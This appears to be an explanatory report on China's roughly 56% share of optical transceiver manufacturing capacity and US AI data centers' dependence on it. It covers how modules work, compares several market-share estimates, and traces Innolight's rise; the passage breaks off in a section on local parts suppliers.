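# China's 56% share of optical transceiver manufacturing and the dependence of US AI data centers

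## What an optical transceiver does and why AI clusters need so many

An optical transceiver, or module, is a plug-in device that turns electrical signals into light, sends the light down a glass fiber and turns incoming light back into electrical signals. US AI data centers cannot run without these modules. The market research firm TrendForce estimated in August 2026 that Chinese suppliers, meaning firms headquartered in China, hold about 56% of the world's contract manufacturing capacity for them. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) analyzed reports from the same month that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese models. How much US AI data centers rely on these suppliers, and whether anyone else could take over, depends in large part on how a module works and how many different companies help make one.

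### The path of one bit

Training a large AI model spreads one calculation over thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), which have to exchange partial results constantly. A bit traveling from a GPU in one row of racks to a GPU in another leaves the first GPU as a voltage and reaches a network card in the same server. The card passes it to an optical transceiver module, which turns it into light. A fiber carries the light to a switch, which receives data on many ports and forwards each packet toward its address. A second module, in the switch's front panel, turns the light back into a voltage. The switch chip picks an outgoing port, and the signal crosses 15 to 25 centimeters of wiring to a third module, which turns it back into light.

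One switch does not have enough ports for every server in a large cluster, so builders arrange switches in tiers. A bit goes from its source server to a first-tier switch, then to a second-tier switch, then to another first-tier switch, and finally to the destination server. If all four hops run over fiber, the bit passes through eight transceivers, one at each end of each hop.

Every fiber link needs a module at each end, and every extra tier of switches adds another layer of links. In an ordinary data center, servers seldom all transmit at once, so builders save money by giving the upper tiers less capacity than the lower ones. GPUs in a training run all transmit at once, so AI clusters usually have as much capacity in the upper tiers as in the lower ones. As a result, large clusters use hundreds of thousands of modules, and the largest use millions. Modules cost far less than the hardware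 they connect, but Counterpoint Research notes that one missing batch can leave billion-dollar GPU purchases idle.

### Why copper gives way to fiber

Over short distances, copper cable does the same job for less money. *Findings of the 2nd Photonics and Electronics Technology for Extreme Scale Computing* (2021), a workshop report on optical links for supercomputers, lists the 3-meter link from a server to the switch at the top of its rack as copper, costing tens of cents per gigabit per second. According to *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025), a paper on optical connections for AI processors, optical links cost more than plain copper, and their lasers draw power and fail more often than copper connections.

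Power use is a serious obstacle to optics inside the rack, where each GPU exchanges roughly ten times as much data with its neighbors as with the rest of the cluster. In the paper's example, a GPU has 14.4 terabits per second of this in-rack traffic. Optics that use 20 picojoules per bit would draw 288 watts per GPU, leaving less power for computing. At 5 picojoules per bit, about what copper needs, the draw would fall to 72 watts.

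Copper cable loses more of a fast electrical signal the farther the signal travels. At high frequencies, current flows mostly near the wire's surface, so less metal carries it and resistance rises. This is the skin effect, and the loss it causes grows with roughly the square root of the frequency. The plastic around the wire also absorbs energy, because its molecules lag behind the rapidly changing field and turn part of the signal into heat. That loss grows roughly in proportion to the frequency. According to Laser Focus World's *‘Optics when you must’ arrives for data centers*, the two effects together can remove more than 90% of a signal's power over 2 meters of good cable at 50 gigahertz.

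Loss also compounds with length. If 2 meters of cable let a tenth of the power through, 4 meters let through a hundredth and 6 meters a thousandth. Single-mode fiber, the thin-cored kind that most data center modules use, still delivers most of the light after 2 kilometers.

Higher speeds require higher signal frequencies. A wire carrying 200 gigabits per second at two bits per pulse carries about 100 billion pulses per second, so the signal's top frequency is near the 50 gigahertz of that example. At 100 gigabits per second, the top frequency is half as high. A receiver can tolerate only a certain total loss, so doubling the frequency shortens the longest usable cable by a factor of 1.4 to 2.

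Industry figures fit this pattern. Semtech's *Addressing the Copper Reach Challenge* gives plain copper cable a reach of 1.5 meters at 100 gigabits per channel and less than 1 meter at 200. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* gives a reach of about 1 meter at 224 gigabits and projects tens of centimeters at 448. Marvell's *Is copper dead?* notes that a rack is about seven feet high, so a 1-meter cable cannot connect every machine in it to the switch, even with the switch in the middle.

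Chips built into copper cables can recover some of that distance. Semtech advertises 5 meters at 100 gigabits per second per channel, and 3 meters at 200, for copper cables containing its chips. Marvell and the cable maker Infraeo showed a 9-meter copper cable running at 800 gigabits per second, with a signal processor at each end that adds power use and delay. Semtech and Marvell sell these chips, so the figures probably reflect favorable conditions. Even at the advertised lengths, the cables span a row of racks at most. A large cluster fills whole halls and has links of tens or hundreds of meters, distances at which copper is not an alternative to fiber.

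### Inside the module

A module plugs into a slot in a switch or network card and has metal contacts at one end and a fiber socket at the other. An outgoing signal usually goes first to a chip called the digital signal processor (DSP). The signal degrades as it crosses the circuit board, so the DSP cleans it up, recovers its timing and helps correct errors, according to a guide to 800G modules from Juniper, a network equipment maker.

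The DSP also encodes the data in PAM4, a scheme in which each pulse takes one of four brightness levels and so carries two bits. The older scheme used two levels, light and dark. With four levels, the gap between neighboring levels is only a third of the full swing, so less noise is enough to flip a bit. Much of the DSP's work is compensating for this. Juniper puts the DSP at more than a quarter of the cost of a typical module. Some modules, called linear pluggable optics, leave out the DSP to save money and power, and the chip in the switch or network card then has to correct the signal.

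After the DSP, a driver amplifies the signal to the voltage the modulator needs, and the modulator varies the laser light's brightness. At the receiving end, a photodetector turns the light into a small current, which an amplifier converts into a voltage for the receiving DSP. EE World describes this sequence for long-distance telecom modules, and the drivers and amplifiers do the same work in datacom modules.

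Tiny lenses, or a small block that holds the fiber ends in a row, guide the light between chip and fiber. A microcontroller runs the module's firmware, monitors temperature and laser current, and reports to the switch. FiberGuide's *Pluggable Optical Transceivers* also lists power circuitry and a memory that identifies the module to the surrounding equipment. The metal housing carries heat away and keeps radio interference in. It also has standard dimensions, so a buyer can put one company's module into another company's switch, which makes swapping suppliers physically easy.

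Module makers have two main ways to produce fast, modulated light. One is the electro-absorption modulated laser (EML), which combines a laser and a modulator on one chip of indium phosphide (InP), a semiconductor that emits light at the wavelengths fiber carries well. The laser shines steadily, and the modulator next to it turns clearer or darker as its voltage changes. Each EML carries one stream of data.

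The alternative is silicon photonics. A continuous-wave (CW) laser, also made of indium phosphide, shines steadily into a separate silicon chip, which splits the beam and modulates each branch. Silicon hardly emits light, so the design still needs the InP laser, but several data streams can share one. A 400G module typically takes four EMLs or two CW lasers, and a 1.6T module takes eight EMLs or four CW lasers. The CW laser is simpler because it never has to switch at high speed, but it must be strong, at 70 to 100 milliwatts in a 1.6T module, because the silicon chip loses some of the light.

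Few companies can make fast EMLs, but ordinary chip factories can make the silicon part of a silicon photonics module on existing lines. A module maker short of EMLs can move toward silicon photonics, but it then has to wait for CW lasers along with other buyers. Links under 100 meters can use a cheaper option, a small gallium arsenide laser that works with thicker-cored fiber.

### Lanes and speed generations

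A module reaches its total speed by running several lanes of data in parallel. Usually, a 400G module has 4 lanes of 100 gigabits per second, an 800G module has 8 lanes of 100, and a 1.6T module has 8 lanes of 200. In versions for distances up to 500 meters, each lane typically gets its own fiber. In versions for 2 kilometers, lanes share a fiber, and each uses a different color of light.

Optical modules are named for their total data rate, so two modules with the same name can have different numbers of lanes. In 2024 Innolight, the Chinese supplier that leads the datacom market by revenue, presented an 800G silicon photonics module with 4 lanes of 200 gigabits per second. An 8-lane 800G module runs each lane at half that speed, so the 4-lane design needs faster components. A 3.2T module would need either 16 lanes of 200 gigabits per second or 8 lanes of 400.

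Doubling the number of lanes means fitting more of the same parts into a tighter space. Doubling the speed of a lane is harder because the laser or modulator, the photodetector, the amplifiers and the DSP must all get faster. New generations are also arriving sooner. Mass production of 800G modules began about four years after that of 400G modules, and 1.6T followed less than three years later, so manufacturers have to start learning to make the next generation soon after they learn to make the current one well.

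### From wafer to working port

The supply chain starts with a company that grows crystals of indium phosphide and slices them into thin wafers, called substrates. A laser maker deposits more layers on the substrate, etches a fine grating that sets the laser's color, and cuts the wafer into chips. Few outside factories offer this whole process, so most laser companies run their own. The silicon photonics chip comes from a silicon foundry, and the DSP comes from a chip designer that chooses its own foundry.

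The module maker assembles all these parts. Workers and machines bond each laser chip to a small carrier that conducts heat and current, then run it hot for a time so that weak lasers fail early. They mount the good ones on a circuit board with the other chips, line up the optics, and cycle the assembly between hot and cold. Finally, they fit the housing, load the firmware, tune the module, test it at three temperatures, and try it in a real switch.

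Lining up the optics is the delicate step. When two identical round beams of radius *w* meet with their centers a distance *d* apart, the fraction of light that gets across is exp(−*d*²/*w*²). Where light leaves a laser chip, the beam's radius is around one micrometer, about a hundredth of the width of a hair. An error of half a micrometer then loses 22% of the light, and one micrometer loses 63%. Lenses that widen the beam relax the tolerance but add more parts to place. Typically, a machine moves a lens or fiber while measuring the light coming through, stops at the brightest point and cures a drop of glue. The glue must not shift anything as it hardens, and the joint then has to hold for years next to hot electronics.

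Lost light matters because an optical link has little to spare. *Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator beyond 200 Gb/s per Lane* (2026), a paper on a compact type of silicon modulator, treats the loss between transmitter and receiver as the main constraint on links that run between racks. Each connector along the fiber loses some light. The transmitter has to produce a large enough difference between its brightest and darkest levels. It also has to keep its four light levels distinct within strict limits set by industry standards, which a module can miss even if it passes data in a bench test.

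Yield, the share of units that come out good, falls as the number of lanes rises. If each lane of an 8-lane module has a 99% chance of being good, independently of the others, only 92% of modules will have eight good lanes. At 97% per lane, the figure falls to 78%. A bad laser found on its carrier can be discarded alone, but one found in a finished module also puts a DSP and all the assembly work at risk. Makers therefore test at many stages, which takes equipment and time. A plant that ships a million modules a year has to move about 2,700 through each station every day.

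The 2021 workshop report listed materials, assembly, testing, yield and reliability among the reasons optics cost so much. Much of the skill in making modules is in tuning machines and catching faults early. Companies learn this mostly by making modules in large numbers, so those that already do have an advantage.

A module that passes the factory's own tests still has to pass the customer's. In qualification, a buyer such as a cloud company tests samples of a particular design in its own equipment and checks that the supplier can build the same thing reliably in volume. When buyer and maker develop a module together, feasibility work can take three to six months, design checks another month or two, and production-line checks a month or two more. Mass production may follow six to ten months later, for a total of 11 to 20 months, which is a large part of a speed generation. Because the housing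 is standard, a technician can swap one supplier's module for another's in minutes, but the buyer takes far longer to approve the new supplier.

Who makes a transceiver therefore depends on which step of the supply chain is counted. Li Na (2026), in *从光模块到光传输，AI竞赛为何离不开中国供应链？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, writes that Chinese firms lead in assembly, testing and fast delivery, while the DSPs and the best EMLs come mainly from companies abroad. An 800G module in a US data center might be sold by Innolight, a Chinese company, and assembled in Thailand. Its most demanding chips might be American or Japanese, with a DSP from Broadcom or Marvell and lasers from Lumentum or Mitsubishi Electric.

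## What the 56% figure measures

TrendForce's 56% figure refers to module assembly. In *China Accounts for 56% of Global Optical Module Manufacturing* (5 August 2026), TrendForce estimates that Chinese module makers will account for about 56% of the world's contract manufacturing capacity in 2026. Exporters that serve the North American market, including Innolight, Eoptolink and Cambridge Industries Group (CIG), will together hold about 46% of global capacity, leaving about 10 percentage points for all other Chinese makers.

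Capacity is what factories could build in a year, and they usually build less. Innolight used 87.3% of its overseas capacity in the first quarter of 2026, when modules were already scarce, according to *From A-share Stars to “A+H” Dual Platforms*, Zhitongcaijing's summary of the prospectus for Innolight's July 2026 share listing in Hong Kong. A maker with fewer orders might use much less, but its idle lines still count in full toward a share of capacity.

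"Contract manufacturing" usually means building modules to other companies' designs or orders, as Fabrinet does, but TrendForce applies the term to the leading Chinese makers in general, including Innolight, which also designs modules. TrendForce does not say in its note whether the world total includes the factories that Coherent, the largest US module maker, runs for its own products. If it excludes them, the Chinese share of all module capacity is probably below 56%. TrendForce also does not break the figure down by speed, so a line that makes old, slow modules may count as much as one that makes 1.6T modules.

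TrendForce's title had already shortened "Chinese module makers" to "China" and dropped the word "capacity". On 11 August the technology site Tom's Hardware published Martindale (2026), *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers*, with a headline that gave China "56% global market share". The article's one-line description still referred to manufacturing capacity.

The 56% figure is a share of manufacturing capacity in 2026, whereas a market share normally means a share of sales, in money or in units. Tom's Hardware's *US mulling ban on key Chinese networking tech* had blurred a similar distinction by repeating a Reuters figure for Innolight as 27% of "the global market". That number matches Counterpoint Research's estimate of Innolight's share of datacom transceiver revenue in 2025. Subtracting 27% from 56% to get a 29% share for the remaining Chinese firms would be meaningless,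 because the two figures measure different things in different years.

The headline was close to the truth by accident. Research firms that do count sales put the Chinese share at around 60%.

### Other estimates

Cignal AI, a US market research firm, attributes roughly 60% of datacom optical component revenue to suppliers headquartered in China. Innolight alone had $2.6 billion, or 34%, of the $7.7 billion worldwide total in the first quarter of 2026. Innolight, Eoptolink and HG Genuine, another Chinese module maker, together had 51%. Counterpoint Research credits Chinese suppliers with nearly two-thirds of units and about 60% of datacom transceiver revenue.

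Figures from LightCounting, an optics research firm, mostly circulate second-hand. *From optical modules to chips* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, cites LightCounting as ranking seven Chinese firms among the top ten vendors, with a combined share above 60%. Fibre Systems' *LightCounting report* dates the latest top-ten list to May, so Xinhua probably used that one.

The most detailed breakdown, by the consulting firm Frost & Sullivan, appears in *Industry Overview*, a chapter of a draft Hong Kong listing document from a small module maker in Wuhan, which paid 500,000 yuan for the research. The chapter doesn't name most of the suppliers it ranks, but its descriptions make the large ones recognizable. For instance, Bamboo Works' *Optical communications leader Eoptolink plans Hong Kong listing* gives 2008 as Eoptolink's founding year and 24.84 billion yuan as its 2025 revenue,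 which match the description of the second-ranked firm. The eight Chinese firms in the ranking together account for 57% of transceiver revenue. The full Chinese share is probably higher, because another 27% belongs to smaller suppliers that Frost & Sullivan does not sort by country.

| Source | Published | What it counts | Period | Chinese suppliers | Leading firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | 5 August 2026 | Contract manufacturing capacity | 2026, estimated | 56% | Exporters including Innolight, Eoptolink and CIG: 46% |
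| Cignal AI | August 2026 | Datacom optical component revenue | First quarter of 2026 | About 60% | Innolight 34%; with Eoptolink and HG Genuine 51% |
| Counterpoint Research | 4 August 2026 | Units supplied | Not stated | Nearly two-thirds | Not given |
| Counterpoint Research | 4 August 2026 | Datacom transceiver revenue | 2025 | About 60% | Innolight about 27% |
| LightCounting, in Xinhua | June 2026 | Market share, basis not stated | Not stated | Over 60% | Seven of the top ten vendors |
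| Frost & Sullivan, in *Industry Overview* | 2026 | Revenue from all transceivers, datacom and telecom | 2025 | At least 57% | Innolight 23%, Eoptolink 15% |

### Why the numbers differ

An invented example shows how one set of firms can produce several different shares. Suppose the world has three module makers:

| Firm | Headquarters | Yearly capacity | Modules shipped | Average price | Revenue |
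|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | China | 5 million | 5 million | $500 | $2.5 billion |
| Y | China | 2 million | 1 million | $200 | $0.2 billion |
| Z | US | 3 million | 2 million | $900 | $1.8 billion |

The Chinese suppliers, X and Y, have 7 million of the 10 million units of capacity, or 70%. They ship 6 million of the 8 million modules, or 75%, and earn $2.7 billion of the $4.5 billion in revenue, or 60%. If 3 million units of X's capacity are in Thailand and 1 million of Z's are in China, then factories in China have 5 million units of capacity, or 50% of the total.

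As in the example, Counterpoint puts Chinese suppliers' share of modules shipped (two-thirds) above their share of revenue (60%). If both figures cover the same modules and the same year, which Counterpoint does not make clear, the average module from a non-Chinese supplier sells for about a third more than the average module from a Chinese one.

The gap between capacity and revenue can be much larger. The Wuhan maker could build 4.2 million modules in 2025, according to *Business*, another chapter of its listing document. Innolight's annual capacity in early 2026 was 39.6 million, about nine times as much, but its 2025 transceiver revenue was about 30 times the Wuhan maker's. At the end of 2025 the Wuhan maker could build only 0.6 million modules a year at 800G or faster, so most of its capacity was for cheaper products.

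The share also depends on whether telecom modules are counted. Frost & Sullivan puts the whole transceiver market at 161.8 billion yuan in 2025, of which datacom made up 114.9 billion. Innolight's revenue of 37.5 billion yuan is 23% of the whole market, but would be 33% of the datacom market if all of its sales were datacom. In *China's Innolight Seeks USD8 Billion in Hong Kong's Largest Listing*, Wei reports a similar gap in the company's prospectus, which gives Innolight 21% of all optical interconnect sales in 2025 but 28% of high-speed datacom sales.

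Cignal's category is broader than modules because it includes sales by laser makers such as Lumentum and Mitsubishi Electric. A Lumentum laser inside an Innolight module is probably counted twice, as Lumentum's revenue and in the module's price. This double counting would lower the Chinese share, since most makers of high-end lasers are American or Japanese. It may also help explain why the total in Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Surpasses $19B in 2025* (2026) is higher than Frost & Sullivan's datacom figure, which converts to about $16 billion.

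None of these estimates sorts modules by factory location, although TrendForce's note sometimes refers to modules from Chinese suppliers as "manufactured in China". The Wuhan maker has a plant in Penang, Malaysia, that concentrates on modules of 400G and above. Sorting by headquarters would count that plant's modules as Chinese. Conversely, Coherent does some of its manufacturing in China. A US ban could cover different modules depending on whether it follows ownership or factory location. Classifying a supplier by headquarters can also require judgment. Counterpoint lists Source Photonics among the Chinese suppliers, while Cignal treats it separately as a firm that manufactures in China.

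The year of an estimate also matters because the market is changing quickly. According to Cignal, Innolight's share rose from 25% in the first quarter of 2025 to 34% a year later, while the market doubled. Counterpoint's 27% for 2025 is therefore compatible with Cignal's 34% for early 2026.

### Which measure fits which question

Units and capacity are better measures than revenue of the supply a ban would remove, because a data center needs a certain number of working links. But a US ban on all Chinese suppliers would not remove 56% of the world's modules, since those suppliers could still sell elsewhere. A worldwide share also does not measure how much US buyers get from them. The shortage would depend on how many modules US buyers now take from the banned firms and how much capacity other makers could free up. Buyers outside the US might take the modules that Chinese firms could no longer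 sell there, which would leave more of the non-Chinese supply for US companies.

A buyer's bargaining power depends on how many approved suppliers it has for the particular module it needs. An industry total may not show this. For example, ten firms may make transceivers while only two can deliver enough of the module a buyer needs. Innolight has about 2.4 times the datacom revenue of Eoptolink, the next largest supplier, by Cignal's figures. But Innolight depends on a few buyers. Its five largest customers accounted for more than 75% of its revenue in each year from 2023 to 2025, according to Zhitongcaijing's summary.

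Market share does not measure profit. A module maker's revenue includes money it passes on to the makers of its DSPs and lasers. Innolight's 2025 revenue was 38.2 billion yuan and its gross profit was 15.9 billion, so production costs, including purchased chips, were about 58% of revenue. Some of that money went to companies outside China. In Cignal's view, US companies such as Lumentum and Broadcom sell the parts with the highest margins.

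### Shares in 800G and 1.6T modules

Large AI clusters use fast modules, while an overall share also includes telecom optics and older datacom modules. According to Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026), almost 20 million datacom modules of 400G and above shipped in the first quarter of 2026, and most were 800G. Cignal does not publish vendors' shares for each speed, because Cignal AI receives the detailed shipment data anonymously. Frost & Sullivan's revenue figures for 2025 are the best substitute:

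| Supplier | All transceivers | 400G and above | 800G and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms in the ranking | 57% | 62% | 73% |
| Innolight | 23% | 29% | 39% |
| Eoptolink | 15% | 18% | 21% |
| Coherent | 13% | 8% | 8% |
| Smaller suppliers, country not given | 27% | 27% | 18% |

The Chinese firms' share of revenue is higher for faster modules, while Coherent's is lower. The Chinese firms had only about 47% of revenue from modules slower than 800G. Frost & Sullivan expects modules of 800G and faster to grow from 40% of transceiver revenue in 2025 to 65% in 2026. If the Chinese firms' share of each category stayed the same, this shift would raise their overall share from 57% to 64%.

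If buyers elsewhere had bought only Chinese transceivers in 2025, non-Chinese suppliers could in theory have met North America's total demand, but not its demand at the speeds AI clusters use. North America accounted for 38% of transceiver revenue that year, and non-Chinese suppliers sold at most 43%. At 800G and above, non-Chinese suppliers sold at most 27%. North America's share of demand at those speeds is probably above 38% because, as Counterpoint notes, US export controls on AI chips keep Chinese cloud companies in smaller clusters that use 100G and 400G modules.

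The Wuhan maker paid for these figures, but it had little reason to exaggerate its rivals' lead. Its own share at 800G and above was 0.5%. Data from a second research firm, LightCounting, also support the result. The Next Web's *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres* cites these data by way of the Chinese business outlet Caixin and reports that Innolight and Eoptolink have more than 60% of the market at 800G and above, compared with 60% in Frost & Sullivan's figures. Xinhua's figure for Innolight, over 40% of the 800G market in 2025, is also close to Frost & Sullivan's 39%, although Xinhua names no source.

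There is much less evidence for 1.6T modules. Xinhua puts Innolight's share of that market at an estimated 50% to 70% in 2025, again without citing a source. Cignal reports that nearly all 1.6T modules now use silicon photonics, and Innolight's prospectus describes the company as the largest seller of silicon photonics modules in 2025. These two claims are consistent with Innolight having a large lead in 1.6T modules, but they don't establish how large it is.

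The 2025 share may no longer hold, because production is growing so fast. Cignal expects more than 10 million 1.6T modules to ship in 2026, while the state-run China Securities Journal cites a Citi forecast of 22 million. Innolight probably still sells about half of all 1.6T modules or more, but that estimate is much less certain than the figures for all modules of 800G and above.

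## How Innolight and other Chinese firms came to lead

The Chinese lead is recent. In 2012 Chinese manufacturers had only a small percentage of the world transceiver market, according to Hardy's *Chinese suppliers take control of the global transceiver market*, an article in the trade magazine Lightwave based on LightCounting's research. US companies had contributed to their rise about a decade earlier by moving factories to Asia.

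### From the telecom crash to 2021

In the late 1990s, telecom companies bought far more optical equipment than they turned out to need. After the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, demand collapsed and prices fell. JDSU, Finisar and other large US makers moved manufacturing to Asia to cut costs, as Wang Runlian (2026) recounts in *美国要禁中国光模块，微软先急了，白宫已经被厂商“围攻”*, an article for the Chinese news site Guancha. Wang thinks this let Chinese firms gain production experience and build up local suppliers, but gives no figures for how much production moved.

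US companies kept designing and selling modules for years after they moved assembly. But by 2020 most US and Japanese suppliers had left the market, according to LightCounting's *Cisco and Huawei are catching up with the leaders* (2023). Chinese competition pushed some out, while others had more profitable products to sell. LightCounting describes transceivers as a low priority for Broadcom and Intel, and Cignal AI argues that US companies selling high-margin components do not want to make modules. Lumentum left the module business and returned only recently, by buying the module maker Cloud Light.

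Chinese makers began with telecom customers at home. By early 2023 they supplied almost the whole world market for modules used in home fiber broadband and in the links between cell-tower antennas and base stations. One of them, apparently the optics business of the appliance maker Hisense, says in a listing document filed with the Hong Kong stock exchange that its world lead in home-broadband modules began in 2012. It bought a US component maker that year and the assets of another in 2013, gaining several kinds of laser technology.

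In 2021 the ten largest Chinese suppliers of optical components and modules together earned more than their Western competitors for the first time. According to LightCounting's *Chinese transceiver vendors dominated the market in 2023* (2024), the gap widened over the next two years, mainly because Innolight and a few others sold to US cloud companies.

In LightCounting's ranking for 2022, Innolight and Coherent shared first place, with transceiver sales of about $1.4 billion each. Cisco and Huawei were close behind, partly because LightCounting had started counting modules made by network equipment companies. Innolight alone ranked first in 2023. Lightwave's *Innolight named as the #1 optical transceiver supplier of 2023* lists the rest of the top ten as Coherent, Huawei, Cisco, Accelink, Hisense, Eoptolink, HG Genuine, Source Photonics and Marvell. By the 2025 ranking, Eoptolink had moved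 from seventh to second.

### Innolight from 40G to 1.6T

Liu Sheng founded Innolight in the eastern Chinese city of Suzhou in 2008. He had a doctorate from Georgia Tech and had worked for several US companies, including the telecom equipment maker Lucent and the optics firm Opnext, according to The Wire China's *Company in the News Zhongji Innolight* (2026). His first investors included venture funds and a Suzhou Industrial Park investment company now called Oriza Holdings.

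In September 2014 Google Capital, one of Google's investment funds, put about $25 million into Innolight. It then held 20.2% of the company, according to AVCJ's *Google, Lightspeed-backed Innolight files for US IPO*. Google also provided more than half of Innolight's $121.5 million revenue in 2014, or more than $60 million. LightCounting estimated the whole market for cloud data center modules of 40G and above at $376 million that year. 40G was the fastest commercially practical speed for data centers, and Innolight led the 40G market with 37% of revenue.

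Innolight applied in June 2015 to list on Nasdaq and raise up to $100 million, but withdrew the application in December 2016, according to Renaissance Capital's *Optical network company InnoLight Technology withdraws $100 million IPO* (2016). It became part of a listed company in 2017, when Zhongji Equipment bought it for 2.8 billion yuan, or about $412 million. Zhongji, which was listed in Shenzhen, had started out making production lines for washing machine motors. The combined company took the name Zhongji Innolight, and Liu now runs it. In June 2026 it was worth $221 billion. Google's parent company no longer owns a stake.

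Innolight was early with each new speed. In March 2015, it announced a full family of 100G modules and planned to start volume production within months (Innolight, 2015). By 2017, it was showing 400G modules at a European trade fair. The consulting firm CIC, which Innolight cites in its reports to investors, credits the company with the first silicon photonics modules at 400G, 800G and 1.6T. However, Eoptolink, Coherent and Nvidia are narrowing Innolight's lead in 800G shipments, according to Cignal AI's *Optical Component Revenue Reaches Nearly 25B in 2025* (2026).

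### Innolight's results and orders in 2026

Innolight took in 41.8 billion yuan (about $6.2 billion) in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. The figures below come from Zhongji InnoLight's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 14.8 billion yuan | 41.8 billion yuan |
| Share of revenue from outside mainland China | 86.4% | 94.8% |
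| Gross margin | 38.7% | 45.8% |
| Profit | 4.2 billion yuan | 14.7 billion yuan |
| Research and development | 0.59 billion yuan | 1.15 billion yuan |
| Cash from operations | 3.2 billion yuan | 1.8 billion yuan |

Nearly all the growth came from abroad. Sales in mainland China rose 7.7%, while sales elsewhere more than tripled. The US provided 61.7% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from 57.3% in 2025, according to DealStreetAsia's *China's Zhongji Innolight moves closer to HK listing* (2026). The share that ends up in US data centers may be higher, because some modules sold in other countries probably go into equipment bound for the US.

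Gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose because Innolight sold more of its fastest modules, which are the most profitable. The company's net profit was about 9% of revenue in 2014, compared with 35% in the first half of 2026. US companies that gave up module making in the 2010s left a business that was far less attractive than it is now.

Innolight doubled its research spending in a year, but sales grew faster, so research fell from 4.0% of revenue to 2.8%. Innolight still spent almost as much on research in six months as the Wuhan module maker described earlier took in from sales in all of 2025.

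Innolight's cash from operations fell by almost half, mainly because it paid more for materials, even though its profit more than tripled. A fast-growing company has to buy lasers and chips well before customers pay for the modules. Innolight raised about HK$53 billion ($6.8 billion) when it listed in Hong Kong on 30 July, according to TrendForce's *ZJ Innolight Debuts on HKEX in Record IPO* (2026). It plans to use some of the money to pay suppliers in advance, which few small module makers could match.

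On 6 November Innolight announced that orders from its main customers covered almost all of 2027 and that some customers had already specified their needs for 2028, according to Wang Runlian. The company also reported that shipments of 800G and 1.6T modules had kept rising in the third quarter. Without volumes or prices, it is hard to estimate future sales from the announcement, and a customer's stated need for 2028 is weaker than a binding order. In July Innolight had reported no significant cancellations or delays since the Pentagon added it to the 1260H list of Chinese military companies in June.

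### Eoptolink and the smaller makers

Eoptolink, based in Chengdu in southwest China, is as old as Innolight but succeeded later with US cloud companies. LightCounting noted in 2023 that Eoptolink and HG Genuine were selling directly to cloud companies, as Innolight had done before them. Eoptolink's 2025 revenue was about 65% of Innolight's.

HG Genuine belongs to Huagong Tech of Wuhan, which launched a module in March 2026 with the capacity of eight 1.6T modules. Accelink, a state-controlled company also in Wuhan, sold more than $600 million of transceivers in 2022 but ranked lower than in 2016. Cambridge Industries Group exports to North America but was not in LightCounting's top ten for 2023.

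The fastest-growing of these companies all sold directly to cloud companies, mostly in the US. By 2014, Innolight already had Google as its main customer and led the market for the fastest data center modules. The other firms shifted to direct sales to cloud companies years later or less completely.

### Factories in Southeast Asia and the TeraHop brand

According to LightCounting, US import duties on Chinese-made goods, including transceivers, led many Chinese suppliers to open factories in Thailand, Vietnam and nearby countries. The Wuhan maker started planning overseas production in 2021, opened its Penang plant in 2022 and began building a second phase there in 2025. It is shifting the plant toward 800G and 1.6T transceivers.

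By mid-2026 Innolight was producing in Suzhou, Tongling and Chengdu in mainland China, and in Taiwan and Thailand. The Wire China reports that Innolight plans to invest $700 million in a new plant in Vietnam. Eoptolink is expanding in Thailand, and Cignal AI reports that Chinese suppliers have been adding capacity in Indonesia.

Expansion has continued even though the Trump administration exempted transceivers from the tariffs it introduced in 2025. Future tariffs are still a risk, and a factory in Thailand gives a supplier some protection. Thailand also has cheaper labor, which LightCounting thinks may matter more over time because many young people in China no longer want factory jobs.

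It is unclear how much of the US supply these plants provide. Counterpoint Research reports that final assembly, optical alignment, testing and shipping for US orders often take place in Southeast Asia, but it gives no percentage. Innolight's sales by region do not show this share because they are based on customer location, and a US customer may receive modules from Suzhou or Thailand.

Innolight could more than double its early-2026 capacity. It plans to add capacity for up to 50 million modules a year within three years, using about 30% of the proceeds from its Hong Kong listing, according to a prospectus extract carried by the investment platform Webull. Wei puts the expected proceeds at HK$55 billion, so 30% would be about $2.1 billion. If that covered the whole expansion, each additional module of yearly capacity would cost about $42. The real cost is probably higher, because Innolight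 can also spend its profits on factories. Even so, the cost of buildings and machines is unlikely to limit a large competitor.

Innolight runs much of its foreign business through a subsidiary, TeraHop, which handles research and sales for overseas markets. TeraHop is also the brand name used outside China. The subsidiary has outside investors, who can require the company to buy back their stakes in certain circumstances. The value of those stakes rose from 0.9 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 5.1 billion in June 2026. A company controlled by Liu Sheng also owns about 16% of TeraHop. TeraHop still counts as a Chinese supplier because its parent is Chinese.

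### Which explanations fit the evidence

DIGITIMES's *Why China's AI optical-module dominance is Washington's next target* (2026) attributes the rise of Chinese firms to low costs, fast volume production and closely integrated supply chains. Other common explanations are engineers working close to the production line, joint development with US cloud companies, orders from China's own telecom networks, and state support.

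Like Innolight, the Wuhan maker has Chinese engineers, access to the same kinds of suppliers, a plant in Southeast Asia and strong sales in North America, which provided 68% of its revenue in 2025. Yet Innolight's transceiver revenue that year was about 30 times as large. These shared advantages may help explain why Chinese firms overtook Western ones, but they cannot explain why Innolight is so far ahead of the Wuhan maker.

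#### Labor cost

Low wages brought the industry to Asia and probably helped the first Chinese makers compete, but they explain much less about who leads today. For example, the contract manufacturer Fabrinet has its factories in Thailand and can hire from the same workforce as Innolight's plant there.

Labor is also too small a part of the cost to explain Innolight's lead. Innolight reports that chips, including the lasers, usually make up more than half the material cost of a fast module, and every maker has to buy or produce them. Innolight's production costs were 58% of revenue in 2025. If labor were 10% of those costs, even free labor would add only about 6 percentage points to a competitor's margin. The gap between Innolight and the Wuhan maker that year was 17 points, with gross margins of about 42% and 24%. Innolight's larger share of sales from fast products explains this gap better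 than wages do.

#### Local parts suppliers

China has dense clusters of companies that make lenses, ceramic packages, housings and other parts. Xinhua reports that the main clusters source more than 90% of their parts locally, and credits the clusters with low costs and high yields. A large parts maker with a research center in Suzhou, Innolight's home city, describes itself in a Hong Kong stock exchange filing as the world's largest provider of integrated optical components.

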